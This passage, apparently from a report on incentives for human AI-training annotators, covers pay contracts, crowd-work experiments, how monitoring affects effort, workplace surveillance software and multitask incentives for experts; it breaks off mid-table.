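When pay depends on checks, the requester has to compensate annotators for the risk of an unlucky score, so it is worse off than if it could see directly how carefully they work. More checks reduce the role of luck. Liu and colleagues prove that the requester's loss then shrinks both when pay is proportional to the score (linear pay) and when annotators earn a bonus for reaching a threshold, but much faster with linear pay.

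Annotators on a threshold bonus ease off as checks become more reliable. With few checks, even a careful annotator could miss the bonus through bad luck, so it's worth staying well above the threshold. More checks reduce that risk, so a narrow margin is enough.

Suppose the checks are fairly informative (c = 0.9) and the requester pays a bonus to anyone who passes at least 86% of them. An annotator who is careful on 80% of items would pass 86% of the checks on average. Being careful on one more item in every hundred takes effort that the annotator values at 0.5% of the bonus.

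| Number of checks | Share of items the annotator judges carefully | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.4% |

More checking therefore lowers care if the threshold stays the same. The chance of missing the bonus falls slowly, because the annotator's reduced effort offsets most of the added safety. If the annotator had stayed careful on 97% of items, 200 checks would have cut the chance of failure to less than one in 10,000. Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that, to keep care at a fixed level, the requester has to adjust the threshold and the payments as it adds checks.

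With n checks, the requester's loss compared with perfect observation shrinks in proportion to

1/√(I·n·log n) for a threshold bonus, and

1/(I·n) for linear pay,

where I is the Fisher information in one check, c²/(1 − c²η²), and η is the level of care the requester would choose if it could see it. At η = 0.9, one check with c = 0.9 is worth about 7.5 checks with c = 0.5.

| Change in checking | Remaining loss, threshold bonus | Remaining loss, linear pay |
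|---|---|---|
| From 100 checks to 200 | 66% | 50% |
| From 100 checks to 1,000 | 26% | 10% |
| From c = 0.5 to c = 0.9, same number of checks | 36% | 13% |

No other contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does. But the formulas give only the rate, not the loss's starting size, so a bonus could still be cheaper for a requester that makes only a few checks.

The result also depends on annotators being able to reduce their effort gradually. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii studied workers who choose from a short list of effort levels, and found that a threshold bonus is the best contract for them and that its loss shrinks exponentially. If Anna's only real choice is whether to read both answers, a simple bonus may work very well. Liu and colleagues consider gradual reductions more realistic, and they probably are for long answers, where an annotator can always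 skip one more paragraph.

Annotators' dislike of risk matters just as much. If they cared only about average pay, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single check. Suppose a week of other work is worth $600 to an annotator, and judging 90% of items carefully takes effort worth $45. Being careful on one more item in a hundred then takes another $1 of effort. With c = 0.5, this raises the expected pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point, so pay has to rise by $4 per point.

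The requester could therefore pay $355 plus $4 for every percentage point of the pass rate. The annotator would pass 72.5% of checks and earn $645 on average, just enough to cover the effort and the alternative given up. But if the requester made only one check, the week's pay would be either $355 or $755. With 100 checks, the standard deviation of the week's pay would be about $18. If those 100 checks were better (c = 0.9), the requester would need to pay only $2.22 a point, and the standard deviation would fall to about $6.50.

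### When more money improved crowd work

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) tested whether people respond to pay as these models assume. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. A higher rate makes it worthwhile to do another item, but it doesn't reward doing that item well. Mason and Watts also found an anchoring effect, in which workers who were paid more thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than those who were paid less. Paying by quota, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

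Early results for quality bonuses were also discouraging. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 incentive schemes and found little variation in quality. Of the four that tied pay to performance, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others had a statistically significant effect. Ho, Suri and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents.

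Ho and colleagues tried much larger bonuses. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread a 500- to 700-word article with 20 spelling errors inserted. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents, and some could earn another $1 if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers offered no bonus.

Surprisingly, workers who received the additional $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more errors. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers feared rejection, which on Mechanical Turk means losing the payment and damaging one's approval rating. When the researchers told workers without a bonus that finding a single error would guarantee their base pay, those workers found 1.5 fewer errors.

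Ho and colleagues propose a model in which workers weigh the effort of being careful against how much they believe it raises their chances of receiving the base payment and the bonus. Suppose a worker believes that being careful raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. Care then adds 7.5 cents to the worker's expected pay if the payment is 50 cents, and 22.5 cents if it is $1.50. A worker who would need at least 15 cents to justify the extra effort would be careful only at the higher rate.

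Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts may have found no effect of higher pay on quality because the instructions in Mason and Watts's study had already shaped workers' beliefs about what the requester would accept. A worker who is sure of being paid for adequate work has no reason to do it better when the rate goes up.

Conditional bonuses were much cheaper than unconditional ones. About 47% of workers earned the conditional bonus, so the average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50. Each additional error found cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

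A further experiment varied the threshold for earning the bonus. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the errors that others found did better than those with no bonus, though the evidence for the 25% group was weaker. A 100% threshold made no significant difference, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find five errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, although 25% of the 20 errors is also five. This fits the prediction that people who know the threshold do just enough to pass it, but the five-error group didn't stop reading earlier, so that may not be the full explanation.

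The size of the bonus mattered too. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and for bonuses from nothing to $1, each additional dollar went with 1.4 more errors found. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, by contrast, found that the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. The smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment, so it may have been enough to bring out workers' best effort, but the study had no group without a bonus to test this. It also found that workers put in more effort when the bonus rose between two tasks and less when it fell, so a requester that starts with generous bonuses may have trouble reducing them.

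### Why bonuses work for some tasks and not others

Ho and colleagues tested a $1 quality bonus on four tasks. The bonus improved work only on the two tasks where people who spent more time did better.

| Task | Link between time and quality without a bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 0.42 more errors found per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between images | 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than with $1.50 of guaranteed pay |
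| Transcribing handwriting | Not significant | Not significant overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | Not significant | Not significant |

Workers without a bonus transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They averaged only 75.4% on the speech, but they probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened. Paying Ben more to judge programs he doesn't understand would fail for the same reason.

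The researchers recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus. The pilot is cheap, but the plot can mislead because slower workers may simply be more conscientious or more skilled. For pairwise comparisons, the effect of time on quality is likely to vary between items. More time should help an annotator find a hidden error in a long answer, but not choose between two equally accurate answers that differ only in tone.

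Newer experiments suggest that requesters should often clarify the task before raising the pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to label images with clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Everyone received £4.50, and half the groups could also earn £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with the vague standard. Annotators with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%, but they took 32% longer per image than those with neither. Laux and colleagues concluded that clear rules were the more cost-efficient way to improve accuracy.

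*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people on Prolific, in which a performance bonus had no consistent effect. Participants checked an AI's suggestions for carbon dioxide emissions figures in tables from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they accepted more incorrect suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Correcting an error took more work than accepting it, so participants could save effort by letting errors through. A requester in this position could try paying for each valid correction to compensate for the extra work.

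Workers are more optimistic about bonuses. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% said that bonuses increase their effort, and 49.3% said the same of higher ordinary pay. But some said bonuses motivate them only when the requester has a good reputation, because otherwise they can't be sure it will pay. One worker warned that extremely high rates make people rush to complete as many items as possible before others finish the batch.

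### The fear of losing future work

Annotators on a flat hourly wage still have a reason to be careful if they want to keep the job. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that when employers can't watch workers closely, the fear of losing a well-paid job can deter shirking. Suppose carelessness saves an annotator effort worth s per hour, the requester catches it with probability q per hour and then ends the work, and keeping the job is worth V more than the annotator's next best option. Care is worthwhile when

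q·V ≥ s.

If carelessness saves a worker $4 an hour and the requester has a 5% chance of catching it each hour, the job must be worth at least $80 more than the worker's next best option to make care worthwhile. If the job is worth only $20 more, the chance of detection must be at least 20% an hour.

V includes everything the annotator would gain over the rest of the engagement, so even a well-paid gig may be worth little more than the alternative if it ends soon. Suppose the job is worth $2 an hour more than the next best option, after allowing for the effort of working carefully. An annotator who is careless gains $6 an hour until the requester notices or the work ends. With h hours left, being careless for all of them is worth

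(6/q)·(1 − e^(−q·h)).

With 5% detection, this falls below $80 when about 22 hours remain, and the annotator stops being careful. With 20% detection, that happens when about 5.5 hours remain.

| Length of engagement | Careful hours with 5% detection | Careful hours with 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 20 hours | 0 | about 15 |
| 180 hours (six weeks at 30 hours) | about 158 | about 175 |

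So the same hourly premium and checks produce no care in a five-hour gig and nearly constant care over six weeks. The requester could also encourage care in the final hours by paying $80 at the end to everyone it has not dismissed, or by offering good annotators a place on the next project. If it will need more labels anyway, offering them more work may cost very little.

Wrongful dismissals weaken the incentive to be careful. If the requester mistakenly dismisses careful annotators with probability f per hour, care reduces the risk of losing the job by only q − f. At f = 2%, the job would have to be worth $133 more than the alternative, instead of $80. A requester that dismisses people after a few noisy checks may therefore get less care than one that waits for better evidence.

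Crowd platforms partly make up for short jobs with reputation systems. A rejection lowers a Mechanical Turk worker's approval rating, so a worker who is careless in one five-minute task can lose access to other requesters' work. But this works only if requesters reject bad work, and they often don't. That may be how the spammers in the surgical-image study kept their near-perfect ratings.

Annotators also have less to lose if they can easily get similar work elsewhere. If every platform pays the same rate and accepts new people immediately, V is close to zero and dismissal is little threat. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that employers cannot all solve this problem by paying more than each other. In their model, high wages throughout the market reduce hiring, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a threat.

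Higher pay can also improve quality by attracting better workers, which economists call sorting. *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages* (Hassairi, 2016) reports a field experiment in a US online freelance market, designed to separate sorting from the fear of losing the job. The results suggest that higher wages cause people to put in more effort.

### How vendors' fees affect annotators

When a requester buys labels through a vendor, the price it pays affects annotators only through the pay and deadlines the vendor sets. Tseng and colleagues warn that transactional pricing may encourage speed, and say that a flat rate combined with quality metrics may encourage better work.

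Suppose a vendor receives $3 for each comparison that the requester accepts, and pays its annotators $20 an hour. An annotator who works carefully completes 10 comparisons an hour, and the requester accepts 95% of them, so the vendor receives $28.50. An annotator who hurries completes 15. Even if the requester rejects 10% of these, the vendor receives $40.50 for the same wages. Hurried work remains more profitable for the vendor until the requester rejects about 37% of it.

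The annotators in this example have no financial reason to hurry, but the vendor has a strong reason to set short time limits. If the requester paid the vendor by the hour, the vendor would profit from slow work. A quality bonus for the vendor would make careful work more profitable, but it would change annotators' pay only if the vendor passed it on. Before agreeing on a fee, a requester can ask how the vendor pays its annotators and whether they have time limits.

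Vendors can also leave annotators unpaid while they wait for tasks. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker reported $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. People who answer a union's survey about working conditions may be less satisfied than most, so these figures may not hold for the whole industry.

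Unpaid waiting can remove much of an annotator's reason to protect the job. Suppose a worker with the median pay and hours could earn $13 an hour elsewhere without waiting, which makes the labelling job worth $58 a week more than the alternative. Three hours of waiting a week reduce this advantage to $19. Eight hours make the job worth $46 less than the alternative, so losing it would be no punishment. If other employers also make people wait, the labelling job loses less of its advantage. Waiting may also encourage haste when tasks finally appear, especially if annotators are paid by the item and expect the supply to run out.

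Rejecting work can encourage care, but only to the extent that careful work is rejected less often than careless work. If an annotator earns $2 per accepted item, and the vendor rejects 20% of careless items and 5% of careful ones, careful work earns an average of 30 cents more per item. If unclear standards lead the vendor to reject 15% of careful items as well, the difference falls to 10 cents, even though the vendor is rejecting more work.

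## When closer supervision raises effort and when it lowers it

Quality bonuses and the threat of dismissal work only if the requester can find out who was careless, which seems to be a reason to watch annotators as closely as the budget allows. In standard principal-agent theory, closer supervision raises effort because workers gain less from shirking when they are more likely to be caught.

Some annotators are careful even when nobody is watching, because they enjoy the work, take pride in it or feel loyal to the requester. If they learn that the requester has started recording their screens, they may see this as distrust and stop doing anything the recording wouldn't show. Economists call this loss of willing effort "crowding out".

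### Frey's prediction

The economist Bruno Frey (1993) expected closer monitoring to reduce effort in personal relationships and raise it in impersonal ones, such as those in a competitive market. People who know each other personally often have a "psychological contract", an unwritten expectation of good faith, and closer monitoring seems to break it.

More checking should make crowd workers more careful, because someone who labels forty items for an anonymous requester has little loyalty that checking could damage. An in-house annotator who talks to the researchers every day may already be careful on nearly every item, so closer monitoring would prevent little shirking and could damage a lot of goodwill.

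In-house teams may also need less monitoring because their jobs are worth more to them. Fear of dismissal should keep a worker careful if q·V ≥ s, where q is the hourly chance of detection, V is how much more the job is worth than the worker's next best option, and s is what the worker saves per hour by being careless. If carelessness saves $4 an hour and the job is worth $4,000 more than the next best option, the worker should stay careful even if the chance of detection is only 0.1% an hour.

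Frey's prediction is about personal ties, which don't always match employment status. It implies that a salaried annotator who has never met the manager should respond to monitoring like a crowd worker, and that a freelance doctor who has worked with the same team for three years should respond like a colleague.

Who does the monitoring may also matter. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval (2004) cite survey evidence from Frey and Harry Barkema that managers worked fewer hours when a chief executive monitored them closely, but more hours when an impersonal parent company did. If labelling is similar, a requester could audit a vendor's work without offending the annotators, but the annotators' own team leader would need more tact. Dickinson and Villeval don't consider this evidence conclusive, partly because hours worked are a poor measure of effort.

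### A laboratory test of auditing

Dickinson and Villeval tested the prediction on 182 students in Lyon. Half played principals and half played workers, for 20 rounds. In each round, the worker had one minute to uncover a hidden curve by clicking along it. Output was the height reached, up to 100, and the target was 75. Ordinary steps were free but too slow to reach the target in time, and faster steps cost between 0.4 and 1 point each. Reaching 75 cost 20 points on average, while reaching 40 was always free.

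Before the worker started, the principal chose the probability of an audit, and the worker learned what it was. The principal paid for this choice whether or not an audit took place.

| Audit probability | 0–20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the principal, in points | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 50 | 84 |

Workers earned 100 points unless an audit found that they had missed the target. In that case, they earned 60 points for a height between 40 and 74, and 20 points for anything lower. Stopping at 40 therefore saved a worker about 20 points but risked losing 40. If the probability of an audit was m, a worker who cared only about money would aim for the target when 40·m ≥ 20, or m ≥ 50%.

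To vary personal contact, the researchers gave workers a new, anonymous principal in each of ten rounds. For the other ten rounds, each worker kept the same principal. These pairs first spent five minutes face to face, asking each other about siblings, hobbies and favourite music. They then played side by side, knowing they could discuss each other's decisions afterwards.

The researchers also varied whether the principal's earnings depended on the worker's output. In half the sessions, the principal earned 2.5 points for each unit of output. In the others, the principal received a fixed 180 points. Purely selfish principals would have chosen a 50% audit probability when their earnings depended on output and 30% when their earnings were fixed.

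Principals monitored acquaintances about as closely as strangers, choosing average audit probabilities of 36.1% and 36.9% respectively. They could set a 20% audit probability for free, so choosing no audits was a clear sign of trust, but they did this in only 53 of 1,820 rounds.

Even light auditing prevented most of the worst shirking. With no chance of an audit, 18% of workers stopped below 40, although reaching 40 was free. With any chance of an audit, only about 4% did, and raising the chance made little difference to that figure. The share who reached the target, however, kept rising with the audit probability. About a quarter of workers reached it even with no audits, although a purely selfish worker would have done nothing.

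Personal contact changed how workers responded to audits, but only when the principal shared in the output. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of average output in those sessions, relative to strangers with no audits.

| Audit probability | Strangers | Acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +4.3 |
| 20% | +2.2 | +4.3 |
| 40% | +4.4 | +4.3 |
| 60% | +6.5 | +4.3 |
| 80% | +8.7 | +4.3 |

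In Dickinson and Villeval's estimates, each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of an audit raised output by 1.09 units when the worker and the principal were strangers. Contact between them reduced that gain by 1.10 units, so auditing acquaintances had almost exactly zero effect, although Dickinson and Villeval describe the effect as negative. Contact itself raised output by about as much as a 40% chance of an audit did among strangers.

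The evidence that heavy auditing lowered effort comes from the raw averages, in which output among acquaintances fell once the audit probability passed 50% and recovered only when an audit was certain or nearly so. This threshold makes sense because a 50% chance of an audit is already enough to make a selfish worker aim for the target, so further auditing adds little except distrust. But the gap between acquaintances and strangers above the threshold was significant only at the 14% level, so it could easily be chance.

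The principals also chose the audit probabilities, and audited more after low output. When a pair stayed together, a lazy worker would attract more audits, which would make audits look harmful even if they had no effect. This can't fully explain the results, because principals on a fixed income also audited more after low output, and contact did not weaken the effect of their audits. Dickinson and Villeval suggest that workers resent monitoring less when the principal doesn't profit from their effort, because it looks like enforcement of a fair rule rather than greed.

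The effects were modest. Going from no audits to guaranteed audits raised strangers' output by about 11 units, compared with a typical variation of 13 units around the average. The whole model explained only about 6% of the variation in output.

Dickinson and Villeval published a revised version in 2008, and its abstract is more careful in places. In the working paper they concluded that principals were "not trustful enough" to refrain from monitoring, but in the article they report only that many principals paid for it. They also replaced the claim that monitoring above the threshold crowded out intrinsic motivation with the claim that it crowded out effort. This is closer to what they could observe, since they measured output and not motives. In both versions they conclude that crowding out depends on personal links and on how the two sides share the output.

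The finding about light auditing is probably the most useful for labelling, because it didn't depend on personal ties and a requester can apply it with a few hidden gold questions. The finding about sharing the output suggests that it matters who supervises. A company that profits from the labels resembles the principal who earned more from higher output, while a team leader on a flat salary is closer to the one on a fixed income. Annotators might accept close checking more readily from the team leader. But the participants were students clicking along a curve towards a visible target, and an audit revealed their output exactly. Checks on labels are much noisier, so annotators may also worry about failing them unfairly.

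### Minimum requirements

A 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that control can lower effort even between strangers. The worker had 120 points and chose how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could leave the choice to the worker or impose a small minimum, such as 10 points. Most workers gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

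Crowding out occurred even though the players were anonymous and met only once, so it doesn't require the personal relationship Frey had in mind. It seems to depend on the principal choosing to impose control, since workers gave more when the same minimum was part of the game's rules.

The effect may be smaller than the original study suggested. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported repeating the experiment four times, with 476 people in total. The results largely confirmed that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out its benefits.

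In labelling, the closest equivalent is a rule such as "spend at least three minutes on each comparison". An annotator who would happily have spent five minutes might decide that the requester wants only three. If the laboratory result holds for labelling, the rule should do less harm when it applies to everyone from the start than when a manager imposes it on one person. The size of the effect would probably differ, because giving up points in the laboratory tests generosity and involves no work.

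### Fewer audits at a call centre

Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied employees who phoned people to ask for donations. The callers earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. The employer checked by phoning a sample of donors back, and the researchers experimentally varied the amount of monitoring.

Some callers cheated more when monitoring was weaker, as standard theory predicts, but many did not change their behaviour. In Dickinson and Villeval's summary, employees who thought the employer was fair did not exploit weaker monitoring. The experiment varied the monitoring but not the callers' opinions of the company, so we can't tell whether better treatment would have made the others honest. Honest people may be more likely to think well of their employer.

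This is probably the closest of these experiments to labelling, because a false pledge, like a guessed label, looks like finished work until somebody checks it. The main difference is that a donor can usually say whether they made a pledge, whereas careful people may disagree about which of two answers is better.

If annotators vary as much as the callers did, average quality will be a poor guide to how much checking a team needs. Suppose a requester cuts back its checks on 50 annotators who each judge 90% of items carefully. Forty carry on as before, and ten drop to 40%. The average falls to 80%, which could look like a small drop in everyone's care. Supervising the whole team more closely would then annoy the forty whose work hadn't changed. About 31 informative gold questions (c = 0.9) per person would be enough to tell the two groups apart, so the requester could deal with the ten directly.

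### Contact without control

A requester can also bring annotators closer without monitoring them, for example by explaining what the labels are for. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner (2013) tested this on about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers, who all did the same task, labelling medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They gave the other two groups no explanation, but told one of them that they would throw its work away.

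| What workers learned | Quantity, compared with no explanation | Quality, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The labels help medical researchers | Higher | No significant change |
| The researchers will discard the labels | No change | Lower |

People were also more likely to take part when they knew about the medical purpose. Knowing it kept them working but did not make them measurably more careful, although believing that the work was pointless did make them less careful. Because this was a real labelling task with random assignment, the findings carry over to other crowd work better than those from most laboratory games. But the workers knew the requester for only a few minutes, so the study can't show what a shared purpose does over several months.

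People may work harder after meeting someone who benefits from their work than after reading about them. In a 2007 field experiment by Adam Grant and colleagues, university fundraisers who had briefly met a student on one of the scholarships they were funding spent far more time on the phone a month later and raised more money. Fundraisers who only read a letter from the student did not improve. A researcher could similarly join a call to show annotators how last month's labels changed the model. This may work less well for annotation, because fundraisers improve mostly by making more calls, while annotators would need to read more closely.

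Contact can also improve labels without any change in effort, since OpenAI's chat room and video calls let labellers ask what an instruction meant.

Many data workers don't know what their labels are for. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for The Verge, in a report also published in Chinese on the news site 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Projects had code names, managers referred only to "the client", and contracts prohibited workers from naming the client even to colleagues. Going by Chandler and Kapelner's results, this secrecy alone might not reduce care much. Stopping a project after two days without explanation could reduce care more, if workers conclude that nobody wanted their work.

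The purpose of AI training can also discourage annotators. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. An annotator who believes this may not work harder after hearing how much the model has improved.

### Tracking software in data work

In 2025 and 2026, several companies monitored data workers with software that recorded their computer activity rather than checking their labels. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to write and grade training data, required workers to install a program called Insightful. According to Dzieza, it timed their work to the second and monitored what they did on the computer. Mercor could deduct from their pay any time that the software classed as unproductive. Workers who did not type for a few minutes got a message asking whether they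 had been working.

Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, takes a picture of workers' screens about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the platform's August 2026 notice about this monitoring. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and says the tool can't record from the webcam or microphone. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then can't do paid work on projects that require it. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

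In a separate dispute over trackers on Outlier's website, the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale in October 2026, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found they could use the data to replay the whole session, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public. Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026).

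Employers also track some in-house staff this way. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its tutors, the employees who train its chatbot Grok, to install a program called Hubstaff. ComplexDiscovery's *When Innovation Meets Intrusion* reports that the order covered tutors without a company computer, who had to install it on their personal computers. Hubstaff can record websites, applications, keystrokes and mouse movements and take regular screenshots, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI sparks employee backlash over mandatory surveillance software*. If Frey is right, tracking should do the most harm here, at least if the tutors knew their managers personally. The reports describe employees' objections but not whether the quality of their work changed.

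Real-time monitoring is also common in poorer countries, where vendors do much of their labelling. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes systems that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

### What the software can measure

Monitoring tools mostly measure whether someone is present, how fast they work and what is on their screen. Careful labelling is largely reading and thinking, which produce little that these tools can measure.

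| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged hours | Whether the program was running during the hours billed | What the person was doing |
| Keyboard and mouse activity | Long absences | Reading, watching and thinking |
| Time per item | Work too fast for anyone to have read the text | Whether a slow worker was concentrating |
| Screenshots | Unrelated websites, or a chatbot in another window | Anything on a phone, and whether the worker read the page |

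Screenshots catch chatbot use better than they measure care. If someone has a chatbot on the screen for ten seconds per item, an image taken once a minute has a one-in-six chance of showing it. Over 20 items, the chance of catching it at least once is about 97%. The worker can avoid detection by using a phone, and an annotator who only looked up a word could produce an identical image. A rule that suspends people after one image therefore risks punishing careful annotators, which weakens everyone else's reason to be careful.

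An activity score can penalise care. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes working for an AI-training platform that treated mouse movement as productivity. Workers who scored below 65% risked restrictions on their access to work. Salomons started moving the mouse while reading, and later stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video. If the score was the share of time with some activity, anyone who spent more than 35% of a task reading without other activity would have fallen below the limit, even if they typed constantly the rest of the time. Such a rule will drive away the workers most willing to read, or lead them to move the mouse just to keep their score up. This is one person's account of one platform, but the incentive would be the same for anyone scored this way.

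Time limits distort the record in a similar way. A television writer in Dzieza's report turned Insightful off while reading instructions, to look faster, and finished overdue tasks without pay. Suppose a task takes four hours, including half an hour of reading instructions, and the limit is three and a half hours. If annotators read off the clock, the log will show everyone meeting the limit, and the vendor may conclude that the limit is generous. The annotators lose an eighth of their pay, which they can avoid only by reading less.

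Another worker's time limit for writing questions that a model couldn't answer fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the text sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. Preventing this use of chatbots is one of the main reasons companies give for monitoring. The time limit had made honest work too slow, and she could switch the monitor off. Crowding-out theory would suggest that she was offended by distrust, but she doesn't seem to have been.

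Workers may also be slow for reasons unrelated to effort. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A tracker would record their hesitation as lost time, although the remedy is better instructions.

### Employers' reasons and workers' objections

Scale says monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidential material and ensures that the company pays people correctly. Data companies told Dzieza they need monitoring to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI, because they sell verified human expertise. A vendor that pays by the hour needs some evidence of the hours worked, and copied chatbot answers can make labels worthless. Salomons accepted time tracking for much the same reason and objected only to the productivity score.

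Most of these reasons justify a narrower system than some of the companies use. To pay for the right hours, a vendor needs start and finish times, not a score for mouse movement. Screenshots limited to the labelling window would protect an annotator's private messages, though they would no longer reveal a chatbot in another window. Sending workers' data to outside companies does nothing to deter shirking and could reduce workers' trust. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *'Bossware' Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* tested nine monitoring programs, including Hubstaff, and found that all nine shared identifying details about workers with third parties.

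How workers respond to monitoring may depend on what they think the data will be used for. In a survey experiment for *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that surveillance data might be used to train AI said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. These are stated intentions, and people may do less than they say. But *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on Reddit posts and interviews across many kinds of jobs, reports that some workers did use technical tricks to resist monitoring. For a requester that buys explanations along with labels, workers' reluctance to document their work could matter more than some lost time.

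None of these accounts measured whether tracking made labels better or worse. A vendor could find out by randomly giving half its annotators a simple timer and the other half an activity score, and comparing their accuracy on hidden gold questions. If the gold questions are informative (c = 0.9), the vendor would need about 1,100 answers from each group to distinguish average care of 90% from 80% with a 5% chance of error in each direction. That means 100 people per group answering 11 gold questions each, or somewhat more if annotators within a group differ a lot. The test should include long texts, because an activity score is most likely to discourage reading when the text is long.

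## Why measured incentives fail for expert judgement

A test with hidden gold questions works only if somebody already knows the right answers. When a doctor compares two treatment plans or a chemist writes an exam question, the requester usually doesn't know them. Such work is called expert-dependent annotation, which is labelling whose quality only a person with scarce knowledge can judge. Judging it often takes nearly as much work as doing it again.

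### Checking costs nearly as much as doing

Suppose a pharmacologist takes 30 minutes to compare two answers about drug interactions, and a second pharmacologist needs another 30 minutes to judge them independently. Even if careful annotators always matched the second pharmacologist's verdict (c = 1), the requester would need about 290 checks to tell an annotator who is careful on 90% of items from one who is careful on 80%. Those checks would take 145 hours of expert time, and an annotator who completes 20 comparisons a week would need more than three months to produce 290.

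Experts need checking too, whether they label or review, as Liu and colleagues point out. The pass-rate formula shows why this is hard. If the reviewer is careful on a share η′ of items and guesses on the rest, the two experts match on

(1 + c·η·η′)/2

of the items. With c = 0.9, a match rate of 82.4% fits an annotator at 0.9 and a reviewer at 0.8, but it fits the reverse equally well. The requester can't tell from the match rate whose work to worry about.

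If a third expert labelled the same items, the requester would have three match rates, one for each pair, which is enough to work out how careful each expert is. But the requester would have to pay three specialists for each label. And if all three had learned the same outdated dose at medical school, their labels would match and they would look careful, even though they were wrong.

Some expert work is far easier to check than to do. Software can quickly verify a formal proof that took months to find, and a requester can run a program against a set of tests. The tests won't show whether the program is easy to maintain, though, so even here the requester can measure only part of what it wants.

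### Bonuses for the measurable part

Requesters can usually measure some parts of expert work, such as how many items are finished, how long they take, and whether each answer follows the template and cites a source. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus for the measurable parts can be worse than no bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom's opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Their second example is home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. They suggest that homeowners can't measure a builder's attention to detail, so a bonus for speed would lead the builder to take less care. Commercial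 construction is more standardised, which makes quality easier to monitor, and its contracts often do reward punctuality.

The same thing can happen with an expert annotator. Let t be the total care an expert puts into an item, and let the expert's dissatisfaction at giving that much care be (t − 4)²/2. The expert willingly gives 4 units without a bonus and would be less satisfied giving fewer. The care is split between a measured part (format and speed) and an unmeasured part (whether the reasoning is sound). The item's value to the requester is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so the item is worthless if either part gets no care.

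On a fixed wage, the expert doesn't mind how the 4 units of care are divided and follows the requester's instruction to split them equally. With a bonus of 1 per measured unit, the expert adds care until the burden of another unit equals the bonus, which happens when t − 4 = 1, or t = 5. Only measured care earns the bonus, so the expert puts all 5 units into the measured part.

| Bonus per measured unit | Measured care | Unmeasured care | Value of the item |
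|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
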